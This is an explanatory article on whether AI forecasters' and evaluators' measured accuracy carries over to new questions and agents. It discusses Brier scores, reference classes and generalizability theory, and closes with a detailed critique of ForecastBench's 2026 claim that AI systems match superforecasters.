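# Does the measured accuracy of AI forecasters and evaluators carry over to new questions and new agents?

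## What an accuracy figure describes

The accuracy of an AI forecaster or evaluator is the rate at which its predictions or verdicts match the truth on a set of questions with known answers. A forecaster puts probabilities on future events. An evaluator scores another AI system's work, and researchers call it a judge if it is a language model. An assessor predicts, before anyone runs the test, whether another system will succeed at a given task. Here, "predictor" means any of these, and "agent" means any AI system or person they predict or judge. Developers publish accuracy figures for their predictors, and other people rely on those figures for questions and agents that were not in the test.

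Suppose a company announces that its new model is "90% accurate". Somebody counted correct answers on a particular set of questions and got 90%. A reader of the announcement still doesn't know:

- Which questions the company used, and who picked them. If the right answer to nine questions in ten is "no", a program that always answers "no" is also 90% accurate.
- Which agents the predictor faced. A judge that catches nearly all the mistakes of a weak model, whose mistakes are glaring, may catch far fewer from a strong one.
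- Which comparison group stands behind any claim of superiority. Beating a class of undergraduates is a lot easier than beating professional forecasters.
- What information the predictor had. A forecaster with access to betting odds can score well by copying them.
- When the test took place. If a model's training text already contains the outcome of an election, its "forecast" of that election is partly recall.

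The 90% can be perfectly correct as a count and still be a poor guide to next month's questions.

### The Brier score

Percent correct doesn't account for confidence. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 51% chance and one who gave it 99% both count as correct. Forecasting researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

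Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, and 20% and 70% to two that don't. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.49, which average 0.18. The 70% forecast accounts for about nine tenths of the total. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 regardless of what happens.

The score depends on the questions as well as on the forecaster, and a line of algebra makes this visible. If an event has true probability $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected Brier score is

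$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

The term $(f-p)^2$ is the forecaster's error. The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the uncertainty of the question, and skill can't reduce it. The best possible forecaster scores an average of 0.25 on fair coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance. So a Brier score of 0.10 might be mediocre on easy questions or almost impossibly good on hard ones.

### Predictors, questions and their interaction

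An accuracy study amounts to a table with a row for each predictor, a column for each question and a score in each cell. Write the score of predictor $i$ on question $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the predictor effect (how much better or worse this predictor does in general), $b_j$ is the question effect (how hard this question is for everybody) and $c_{ij}$ is the interaction, the part of the score that depends on this predictor meeting this question.

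Suppose the mix of questions changes, so that question $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the weights sum to 1. If every interaction is zero, predictor $i$ scores $\mu + a_i + \sum_j w_j b_j$. The sum is the same for every predictor, so the gap between predictors 1 and 2 is $a_1 - a_2$ whatever the weights are. Accuracy then transfers in rank, meaning that the predictors keep the same order on any mix. It transfers in level, meaning that the figure itself carries over, only if the new questions are also as hard on average as the old ones. A predictor's accuracy can fall from 90% to 70% on harder questions without changing its rank.

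The public ranking ForecastBench uses difficulty adjustment to compare forecasters who answered different questions. This method relies on the additive model. It estimates $b_j$ and subtracts it, which is fair to everyone only to the extent that the interactions are small or average out.

They need not be small. Suppose system A is good at data-lookup questions, where past values of some series carry most of the information (will this share price be higher in a month?), and system B is better at judgement questions (will these two governments sign a treaty by June?). Their Brier scores are:

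| | Data-lookup | Judgement | 50/50 mix | 80/20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| System B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.120 | 0.108 |

B leads on an even mix of data-lookup and judgement questions, but when 80% are data-lookup questions, A leads by a much wider margin, though neither system has changed. On the even mix, the predictor effects are only 0.0025 either side of the average, while the interactions between predictor and question type are 0.0275, eleven times as large, so a small change in the mix can reverse the ranking. The crossover comes at 6/11, or about 54.5% data-lookup questions. On an evenly split 20-question test, replacing one judgement question with a data-lookup question is enough to turn an expected lead for B into one for A.

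An interaction doesn't always reverse a ranking. If A had scored better on both kinds of question, it would lead on every mix of the two, though the size of its lead would depend on the mix. But it might not lead on a third kind that wasn't in the test.

For evaluators and assessors, the table has another dimension, because the score also depends on the agent. A judge may do well on one model's essays and badly on another's, so changing the agents can change how the judges rank, just as changing the questions reorders A and B.

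### The reference class problem

A reference class is the wider group of questions and agents for which someone takes a measured accuracy to hold. Philosophers of probability have argued about how to choose one since the nineteenth century, when the logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* that anything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, each with its own frequencies. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite advice for an Englishman with consumption.

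Hans Reichenbach, who identified probability with long-run frequency, offered the best-known rule, which is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. He held that no inference follows when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. For Venn's patient, someone would have to collect figures on consumptive Englishmen.

Reichenbach's rule is awkward to apply, though it sounds sensible. Suppose an AI forecaster answered 500 questions and got 90% right. Thirty of the questions were about elections, and it got 24 of those right. Four of those thirty were about countries with almost no polling, and it got three right. A user wants to know how far to trust its forecast for next month's election in a country with almost no polling.

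The full set gives 90% with a margin of error of under 3 percentage points, but most of those questions might have been about share prices and the weather. The election questions give 80%, give or take about 14 points. The four closest cases give 75%, with an exact 95% interval from roughly 19% to 99%, so the forecaster could be worse than a coin flip or nearly perfect. A narrower class fits the user's case better but contains less data. Under Reichenbach's rule, the user would probably choose the thirty elections, but would still have to decide how reliable the statistics need to be. The user could also have sorted the questions by time to resolution, by model version or by whether a betting market existed, and got a different figure each time.

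Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide reasoning and decisions, not just Reichenbach's frequency theory. Hájek separates a metaphysical problem (what is the probability of this single case?) from an epistemological one (which probability should I go by?). He thinks the metaphysical problem goes away once we accept that probability is always the probability of one thing given another. Asking for the probability of an event without a condition is like asking how far away Lisbon is without naming a starting point. But he concedes that the epistemological problem remains, and the user with an election next month faces that one.

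### Questions as a sample

Experimental psychologists encountered a statistical form of the same problem and have formulas for it. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert H. Clark criticized his field's statistics in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers typically compared people's responses to two kinds of word. They treated the participants as a sample from a larger population (a "random effect") but treated the words as if they were the only words of interest (a "fixed effect"), then drew conclusions about the two kinds of word in general.

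Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the gap with two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Almost every researcher would choose the title about nouns and verbs, but the usual analysis supports only the title that names the six words. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on how people reason, makes the same point about syllogisms. Researchers want conclusions about all syllogisms, so they have to treat the ones they used as a sample too.

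More participants don't fix this. Say $n$ participants each respond to $m$ words. The variance of the average response, which measures how much that average would move if someone repeated the study with new people and new words, is

$$\frac{P}{n} + \frac{S}{m} + \frac{E}{nm},$$

where $P$ is the variance between participants, $S$ the variance between words and $E$ the leftover noise. Adding participants shrinks $P/n$ and $E/nm$ and does nothing to $S/m$. For an AI test, read "runs" or "models" for participants and "questions" for words. A developer who runs a model 100 times on each of 40 questions has 4,000 answers and still only 40 questions. If Brier scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the choice of questions alone leaves a standard error of about 0.03 on the average, however many runs the developer adds.

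Clark's remedy was to combine two standard test statistics. $F_1$ averages over words to test whether an effect would hold for new people, and $F_2$ averages over people to test whether it would hold for new words. Combining them gives a lower bound, $\min F' = F_1F_2/(F_1+F_2)$, on the statistic that covers both new people and new words. If $F_1 = 8$ and $F_2 = 4$, the bound is about 2.7, which is much weaker evidence than either statistic alone.

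Skipping this step can cause large errors. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, using $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. They also found that Clark's bound overcorrects when items vary little, which makes real effects hard to detect. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between stimuli, modelling that variation cut the standardized effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, so the problem is worse when many answers come from few questions. Westfall and colleagues also note that the ordinary analysis is correct when every participant gets a completely different set of stimuli.

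Slides by Schuurman (2011) summarize a reasonable objection to Clark from Raaijmakers and colleagues, that experimenters rarely pick words at random. They match words across conditions for properties like length and frequency, and careful matching removes much of the bias that worried Clark, so that $F_1$ suffices. The closest equivalent in AI testing is to give every predictor the same questions. This helps because subtracting one predictor's score from another's cancels the question effects $b_j$. It doesn't cancel the interactions $c_{ij}$, which reversed A and B. If nobody sampled a benchmark's questions from a defined population, the formula for sampling error gives the uncertainty for an imaginary population that resembles the test. That population may not resemble the questions users will ask.

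Researchers hold more than words and questions fixed without saying so. Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extends the complaint to tasks and research sites, which psychologists clearly intend to generalize over but seldom model as samples. In AI evaluations, the fixed conditions include the prompt wording, the software around the model, and the month of testing.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing in the 1960s and early 1970s, is a systematic way to handle such lists. The tester names each condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the items, raters or occasions, which Cronbach called "facets". The tester also states the "universe" of conditions over which the score should hold. The tester then runs a first study to estimate how much variance each facet contributes, and uses those estimates to calculate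 how many items or raters a future test needs for a given purpose.

The purpose matters because ranking and measuring level involve different errors. When everyone answers the same questions, only the interaction (together with noise) disturbs the ranking. For the level, question difficulty counts as well. With $n$ questions and variances $\sigma_a^2$ for predictors, $\sigma_b^2$ for questions and $\sigma_c^2$ for interaction plus noise, the two reliability coefficients are

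$$\text{rank: } \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2/n} \qquad \text{level: } \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + (\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2)/n}.$$

Both run from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error). Invented but not outlandish variances for Brier scores, 0.0004 for predictors, 0.03 for questions and 0.01 for interaction plus noise, give:

| Questions | Reliability of rank | Reliability of level |
|---|---|---|
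| 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

On these numbers it takes four times as many questions to pin down the level as to pin down the order equally well.

All of this applies only to new questions from the same population as the test questions. If a company tests its model on exam questions and its customers ask about contracts, testing it on a million more exam questions won't show how accurate it is on contracts. Statisticians who work on AI evaluation have terms for part of this distinction. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed items of a test, and generalized accuracy is accuracy on the population those items are supposed to represent.

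### Three views of accuracy

One view is that accuracy is a stable trait of the predictor. On this view, a predictor that scores 90% on one test may score differently on another, but predictors differ much more in overall skill than in which kinds of question they are good at, so a better predictor is better on nearly anything one might reasonably ask. People already reason this way about driving tests and professional exams, which cover only a small part of what a driver or doctor will meet. On a broad test, a predictor's strengths and weaknesses on particular questions partly cancel, so the score mostly reflects general skill. If one predictor is much better than another on every kind of question, even an unrepresentative sample will show it. But a test can support the assumption that the advantage holds on every kind of question only for the kinds it includes. Extending it to other kinds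 takes some independent reason, such as knowledge of how the predictor works.

The relative view applies Hájek's two-place notion to accuracy, so "A has a Brier score of 0.08" is incomplete without "on an 80/20 mix". On this view, all the scores in the table are equally correct, and there is no fact about whether A or B is the better forecaster except on a particular mix. If a ranking survives several changes of questions, that shows the question sets were alike in the ways that mattered, but it gives no reason to expect the ranking to survive the next change. The view is hard to refute but also hard to apply, since every new question differs from the old ones in some way, if only its date, and on a strict reading no measured accuracy could inform any decision. Its defenders therefore have to accept some classes as close enough, and they need a reason for choosing those classes, which is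 the problem Hájek did not solve.

According to the modelling view, accuracy varies in ways that one can learn from the features of questions and agents. In the example, a single feature explains all the variation. If $w$ is the share of data-lookup questions, A scores $0.20 - 0.15w$ and B scores $0.14 - 0.04w$, so a user who knows her own mix can work out which system to use without running a new test. Real cases would need more features, such as topic, time to resolution and the agent's capability, and some interaction would remain unexplained.

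*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) gives the modelling view some philosophical support. It argues that statistical tools can efficiently minimize the reference class problem across many predictions, though they can't solve it for a single case. It notes that in a perfect class the outcome would be equally likely in every possible subgroup, and that no finite amount of data and computation can find or even verify such a class. A good statistical model could therefore make the user's trust in the forecaster about right across hundreds of decisions, but it would guarantee little about her election question. The model also can't learn the effect of a feature that never varied in the test. For example, if judges were tested only on grading weak models, extending a fitted curve to strong ones is a guess.

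The trait view is the easiest of the three to test, by changing the questions or the agents and checking whether the accuracy ranking holds. A reversal too large to be explained by chance would count against it. Both the relative view and the modelling view allow for reversals, so a reversal alone wouldn't decide between them. The modelling view would be favoured if someone predicted the reversal beforehand from the features of the new questions, and did so better than the old ranking does.

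## ForecastBench: the 2026 claim that AI matches superforecasters

ForecastBench is a public ranking of AI forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute updates every night. For comparison, it also ranks members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

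The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions up to two years later. The claim that AI matches superforecasters therefore depends on extrapolating the superforecasters' accuracy to the newer questions. A direct test would give both groups the same new questions. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

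### How a round works

Every two weeks the institute's software draws up 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from four platforms where people bet on or predict future events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are "dataset questions", which the software writes by filling in templates with data from five sources: ACLED (armed conflict and protests), DBnomics and FRED (economic statistics), Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from 2025, including a market question on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 and a dataset question on whether the Philippines will have more riots over 30 days than its average over the previous year.

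*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, sets out the selection rule. The software gives priority to heavily traded market questions, drops questions that a language model flags as low quality, and takes equal numbers from each source, spread evenly over topics. ACLED supplied 3,220 dataset questions to the original question bank and DBnomics supplied 52, but the rule gives each source the same share. The questions are therefore a sample from a population that the institute designed, and none were chosen because a government or company needed the answer.

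A market question takes one forecast. A dataset question takes up to eight, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

The software fixes each question set ten days before forecasts are due. For a market question, it records the platform's price on that day. A price of 36% means that the crowd gives the event a 36% chance. AI teams receive this price with the question. They have only 24 hours to answer, which makes it hard to submit human forecasts as the AI's.

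ForecastBench has three leaderboards. The tournament board, where the parity claim comes from, accepts any AI system, including ones that search the web or combine several models. The baseline board covers plain models without tools or market prices. New entries spend their first 50 days on a preliminary board, which uses only dataset questions.

### The superforecasters' one appearance

The institute recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days in July 2024. Each received 20 random questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, they moved into a group stage where they could read one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions and forecast more of them. Every question got at least three forecasts, with an average of eight. The leaderboard's "superforecaster" entry uses the median forecast for each question.

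In that first round everyone answered the same 200 questions. The Brier scores that Karger and colleagues reported for the superforecasters, the public and the best AI model were:

| | Dataset | Market | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with market prices) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters did best on both kinds of question, and their overall lead over both Claude and the public was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The order of Claude and the public depended on the kind of question, as with systems A and B. Claude beat the public on dataset questions but lost to it on market questions, and the two nearly tied overall only because the institute gives both kinds equal weight.

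### Comparing people who answered different questions

By October 2025, the leading model, GPT-4.5, had forecast none of the questions that the superforecasters had. Their raw Brier scores were no longer comparable, since one set of questions might have been easier. The institute therefore switched to scores adjusted for question difficulty, which it estimates differently for the two kinds of question.

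For market questions, difficulty is the market's own error. If the forecast is $f$, the market price on the day forecasts are due is $m$, and the outcome is $o$, then the adjusted score is

$$(f-o)^2 - (m-o)^2.$$

A forecaster who averages zero is as accurate as the market, and one who averages below zero is better.

Calculating the superforecasters' score takes four steps. The inputs come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post with rankings recomputed from the institute's public code and data as of 11 August 2026.

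1. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.
2. The institute adds back the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, the "anchor", so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score. The anchor was 0.076935, which gives 0.059635.
3. The square root of 0.059635 is 0.2442.
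4. Subtracting from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives 75.6.

The last two steps compute the Brier Index, which the institute adopted in March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as $(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})\times 100$, so perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. A forecaster who gives 75.6% to every event that happens and 24.4% to every event that doesn't would score 75.6. The index is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right.

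(The post originally claimed that the index, like the Brier score, rewards only honest probabilities. A reader pointed out that this fails for a nonlinear transformation: on a single question, the index pays best for saying 0% or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and added that the ranking is unaffected. The index is computed from the average Brier score, so the order stays the same.)

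Without the adjustment, the superforecasters' score of 0.0830 would convert to an index of 71.2. The adjustment raises their index by more than four points because the market did badly on their questions. Cassi AI, the company with the leading AI system, had an index of 76.6. The adjustment is several times larger than the disputed gap between Cassi AI and the superforecasters.

The anchor also moves whenever new questions resolve, which makes the index awkward to quote. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and Dominus finds that their adjusted score was still −0.0173. The index fell because the anchor rose by 36.9%, which happened because the market did worse on the newly resolved questions.

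The anchor also affects percentage comparisons. In April, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, compared the superforecasters' score of 80.3 with 75.8 for the nearest AI system. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converts these to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, which makes the AI's error about 50% larger. With August's anchor, the same forecasts would give about 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would be about 33% larger. The difference of 0.020 is safer to quote because it is the same in both months.

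Dataset questions usually have no market price, so the institute uses the additive model to estimate their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered. This links superforecasters to 2026 systems only through models that answered some of the same questions as each. Suppose the superforecasters beat model M by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a newer system beats M by 0.04 on later ones. The method puts the newer system 0.01 ahead. But M's training data stops at a fixed date, so M may have become worse at current events since 2024. If it has become worse by 0.02, the newer system's lead over M is inflated by that much, and the superforecasters are really 0.01 ahead.

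The institute limits this problem by removing a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. As a result, no single model of that kind can link July 2024 to mid-2026, and every extra link adds error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

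### The assumption and the evidence for it

For market questions, the comparison assumes that a forecaster's margin over the market doesn't depend on which questions they get. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on 57 questions from July 2024, so the method assumes they would beat it by the same margin on questions from 2026. In the additive model, this means the interactions have to average out between the two question sets. The market also has to be as accurate in 2026 as it was in 2024. The comparison is unfair to the AI if prices have become more accurate, perhaps because traders now use AI, since the market is then harder to beat than it was for the superforecasters, and it is unfair to the humans if prices have become less accurate.

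The institute defends its method with simulations in *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger). The simulations gave different questions to forecasters whose true order was known, then checked how well each scoring method recovered that order. Dominus reports that the difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true order (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores and 0.81 and 0.78 for two other ways of scoring against a reference. Some scenarios deliberately used questions whose difficulty for the market differed from their difficulty for the forecasters.

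This is good evidence that the adjustment is better than no adjustment, but weaker evidence that AI matches superforecasters. Even with a correlation of 0.91 across all the forecasters, two ranked next to each other near the top could easily be in the wrong order, and a simulation can include only the interactions its designers thought of.

The note's stability analysis measures how soon a new entry's rank settles. On market questions, the correlation between early and later rankings levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the top quarter keep their place after 50 days, which is why entries wait 50 days. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint that uses ForecastBench data, reports a similar result from splitting questions into random halves, with a reliability of 0.87 for Brier rankings, pooled over 25 rounds. Both results concern new questions much like the old ones, so they don't cover the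 change from the superforecasters' questions in 2024 to the AI systems' questions in 2026.

Dominus tested part of the assumption on real forecasts, and it failed. When the market's squared error on a question rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67, so forecasters look better relative to the market on questions where the market's error is larger. When questions are sorted by price, the average forecaster likewise does best against the market near 50%. The spread between the extreme groups of questions is 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin.

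This seems to make almost no difference to the comparison, though it could have invalidated it. Among the 90 strongest entries, the spread shrinks to 0.013. When Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool, their score moved from −0.0173 to −0.0179. So one plausible interaction is real, but its effects happen to cancel out here. The check covers only how certain the market was, not topic or the two years between the question sets. Testing those together would require new forecasts from superforecasters.

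### The parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute made the claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published on 16 July 2026. It based the claim on a statistical test for each leading system. The test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. That probability was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers conventionally reject equality when the probability is below 0.05, so the institute did not reject it for any of the four systems.

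A test that finds no difference can rule out only differences large enough for it to detect. Dominus puts a 95% interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 on the superforecasters' margin over the market, which corresponds to an index of about 72.6 to 79.6. Cassi's interval is about as wide. If the two are treated as independent, such a test could detect a gap on market questions only if it were roughly 0.02 or larger. That is more than the superforecasters' lead over the market, and about the size of the April gap between superforecasters and AI that Good Judgment called "striking". The small human sample therefore weakens claims on both sides.

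The overall score is a plain average of the market score and the dataset score. Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions for the superforecasters, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

The institute made two further claims:

- Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. The institute considers these the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgement about one-off events. In August the lead was one index point, or 0.0047 in Brier terms, far inside the margin of error.
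- On the preliminary board, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. The institute expects many of them to stay there, citing its stability analysis. But Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on this board in March 2026, and only one was in April.

The institute was fairly careful about scope, qualifying its title with "likely" and "on ForecastBench". Its caveats are that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time", that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

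In March, Kučinskas and colleagues projected parity for May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. They warned that they had fitted a straight line to a small number of models. The July 2026 date is inside the interval but ten months ahead of the central estimate.

### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment responded to the claim eight days later. It has a commercial interest in the question, because a free or cheap AI system that matched superforecasters would compete with its product. It also knows a great deal about how superforecasters work.

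Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that the human scores are old. AI developers improve their systems every few months, but the superforecasters' scores date from July 2024. People may well have improved since then, particularly now that they can use AI for research. This objection limits the parity claim to 2026 systems matching 2024 superforecasters. It doesn't show that the estimate of the superforecasters' 2024 level is wrong, which would require the assumption about margins to fail.

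Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". In its client work, teams discuss each question and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Even a basic order involves 16 or more forecasters per question. Good Judgment cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project, an earlier research programme, in which teams outperformed individuals. The complaint is partly right, since an average of eight superforecasters worked on each ForecastBench question and they couldn't revise their forecasts after the deadline. But Good Judgment's April statement that they "did not work in teams" leaves out the group stage, which took up roughly the second half of the nine days.

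A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued that the comparison group is too strong. The reader thought it unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which is an ensemble of models. Still, "superforecaster level" on ForecastBench means the level of a small group that interacted briefly, which would probably score better than a typical superforecaster working alone but worse than a full Good Judgment team.

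Good Judgment says that decision-makers should nominate the question topics. It also disputes that market questions are mostly about judgement. The institute's own examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing", because databases can settle them. The climate question supports this criticism well, since past temperatures provide most of the information needed to forecast it. The football question supports it less well, since goals aren't easy to predict just because a database will record them.

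The company adds that it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in its own client work. If that is right, the ranking on ForecastBench doesn't carry over to its clients' questions. However, the company describes the sample as small and gives no scores, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Some superforecasters had expressed similar doubts before the claim. In an institute survey from early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than other groups expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* draws on the full survey report, in which several superforecasters said an early AI win wouldn't mean much. One pointed to the number of AI entries: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

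Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may simply repeat the market price. Bastani and colleagues had documented this themselves in 2025. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. It led the market ranking at the time, ahead of newer models. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention the problem.

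### Interest-rate decisions

In the same month, the Financial Times tested an AI forecasting system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper compared the system with the market and superforecasters on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop the AI from using later information.

The AI system matched the market's accuracy, and its written reasoning suggests that this was because it relied on market odds. It wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 meeting, and it used market odds as its starting point before the September 2025 meeting. The newspaper concluded that the system lacks the judgement to tell when the market is wrong. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped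 below 90%.

Earlier Financial Times analyses had similar results. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes one in which superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets at predicting Fed decisions in 2024–2025.

This is useful evidence because the AI system, the market and the superforecasters all forecast the same events. But it covers only one AI system and one kind of question. The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test includes about 14 of them. Daily forecasts of the same decision add very little evidence, as do extra runs on the same question. These superforecasters also differ from ForecastBench's comparison group because they can update their forecasts until the day of the decision, and they may be especially good at forecasting central bank decisions.

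### Scoring against the market price

In August 2026, Dominus worked out what a system would score on ForecastBench just by copying the price. This is a natural check if a system can score well that way.

The price in the prompt is ten days old when forecasts are due. Over 3,175 resolved questions, its Brier score was 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the price on the due date, so staleness costs about 0.0076. Adding that to the anchor gives 0.0845, and

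$$(1-\sqrt{0.0845})\times 100 \approx 70.9.$$

Someone who only submitted the price from the prompt would therefore score about 70.9, and someone who could copy the due-date price would score about 72.3. The superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system scores 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the published board, 204 scored 70.9 or lower, so most AI forecasters would have improved their market score by submitting the prompt's price unchanged.

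Seeing the market price helps weak forecasters a great deal. The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus calculates a typical market index of 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it.

Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were given, and none did significantly better. With 527 tests, some entries will look better by luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results it accepts as significant. If only one entry is to count as significantly better, its p-value must be below about 0.0001. Cassi's system, at 0.004, and the superforecasters, at 0.017, were the only two entries that would have passed without the correction.

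The method mostly checks out against the institute's documents. The index formula, the use of the market's error as difficulty and the ten-day gap all match, and the arithmetic is reproducible. The counts of 527 and 442 rest on Dominus's own processing of the public data. There are three problems with the interpretation:

- The significance test uses the wrong price for the headline. It asks whether the average adjusted score differs from zero, and zero is the accuracy of the due-date price. The forecasters were given the older and less accurate one. Dominus calls the test "stricter", but it means that "none beat the price they were given" is more than the test can support. On the published board, 69 of 273 entries score above the older price's line and only 34 score above the newer price's.
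- Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for Cassi and the superforecasters, since other people had named both beforehand. That works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard in 2024. It doesn't work for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it was at the top of the board, so any luck in its scores helped to select it.
- The counts suggest that Dominus corrected for winners and losers separately. A single correction covering both would be much more lenient, with 442 clear losers in the pool, and would probably let Cassi and the superforecasters through. Its guarantee would then apply to the list of 444 as a whole, and both winners could be false without breaking it. Separate correction is the better choice for a claim about winners, but the "none" does depend on it.

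The institute told Dominus that the newer price, from the due date, is the right reference for tournament systems because they have tools. A system with web access can look up a fresh price during its 24 hours and get close to 72.3 without any forecasting of its own.

The analysis partly answers Good Judgment's question about copying. One of the leading anonymous entries put 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price, though, as Dominus says, resemblance doesn't prove copying. Unless luck explains the difference, Cassi's system does more than copy, because it scored well above what either price would earn. It may still start from the price and adjust it. An earlier Cassi entry was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which hints at something similar.

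The superforecasters also had the market price, which was attached to all 90 of their market questions. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The market half of ForecastBench therefore measures how much each side adds to a crowd's forecast, which is narrower than general forecasting ability. The parity claim does not cover how AI and superforecasters would compare on questions without a market price.

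### Beyond yes-or-no questions

The autumn superforecaster round would remove the need for most of the extrapolation. Everyone would answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty would cancel and the old baseline would no longer matter. Good Judgment warns that a new round like the last one would relieve the benchmark's basic flaw only temporarily. For now, the closest substitute is Metaculus, where professionals and bots answer the same new questions. They finished summer 2026 in a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

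People who build AI forecasters tend to expect parity to hold up. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, takes the July claim to mean only that AI systems and superforecasters are "statistically indistinguishable". It argues that judgement matters less than forecasters used to think. People often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. This is an independent reason to expect the AI systems' accuracy to carry over to questions that reward research, but a weaker one for questions where there is little to look up.

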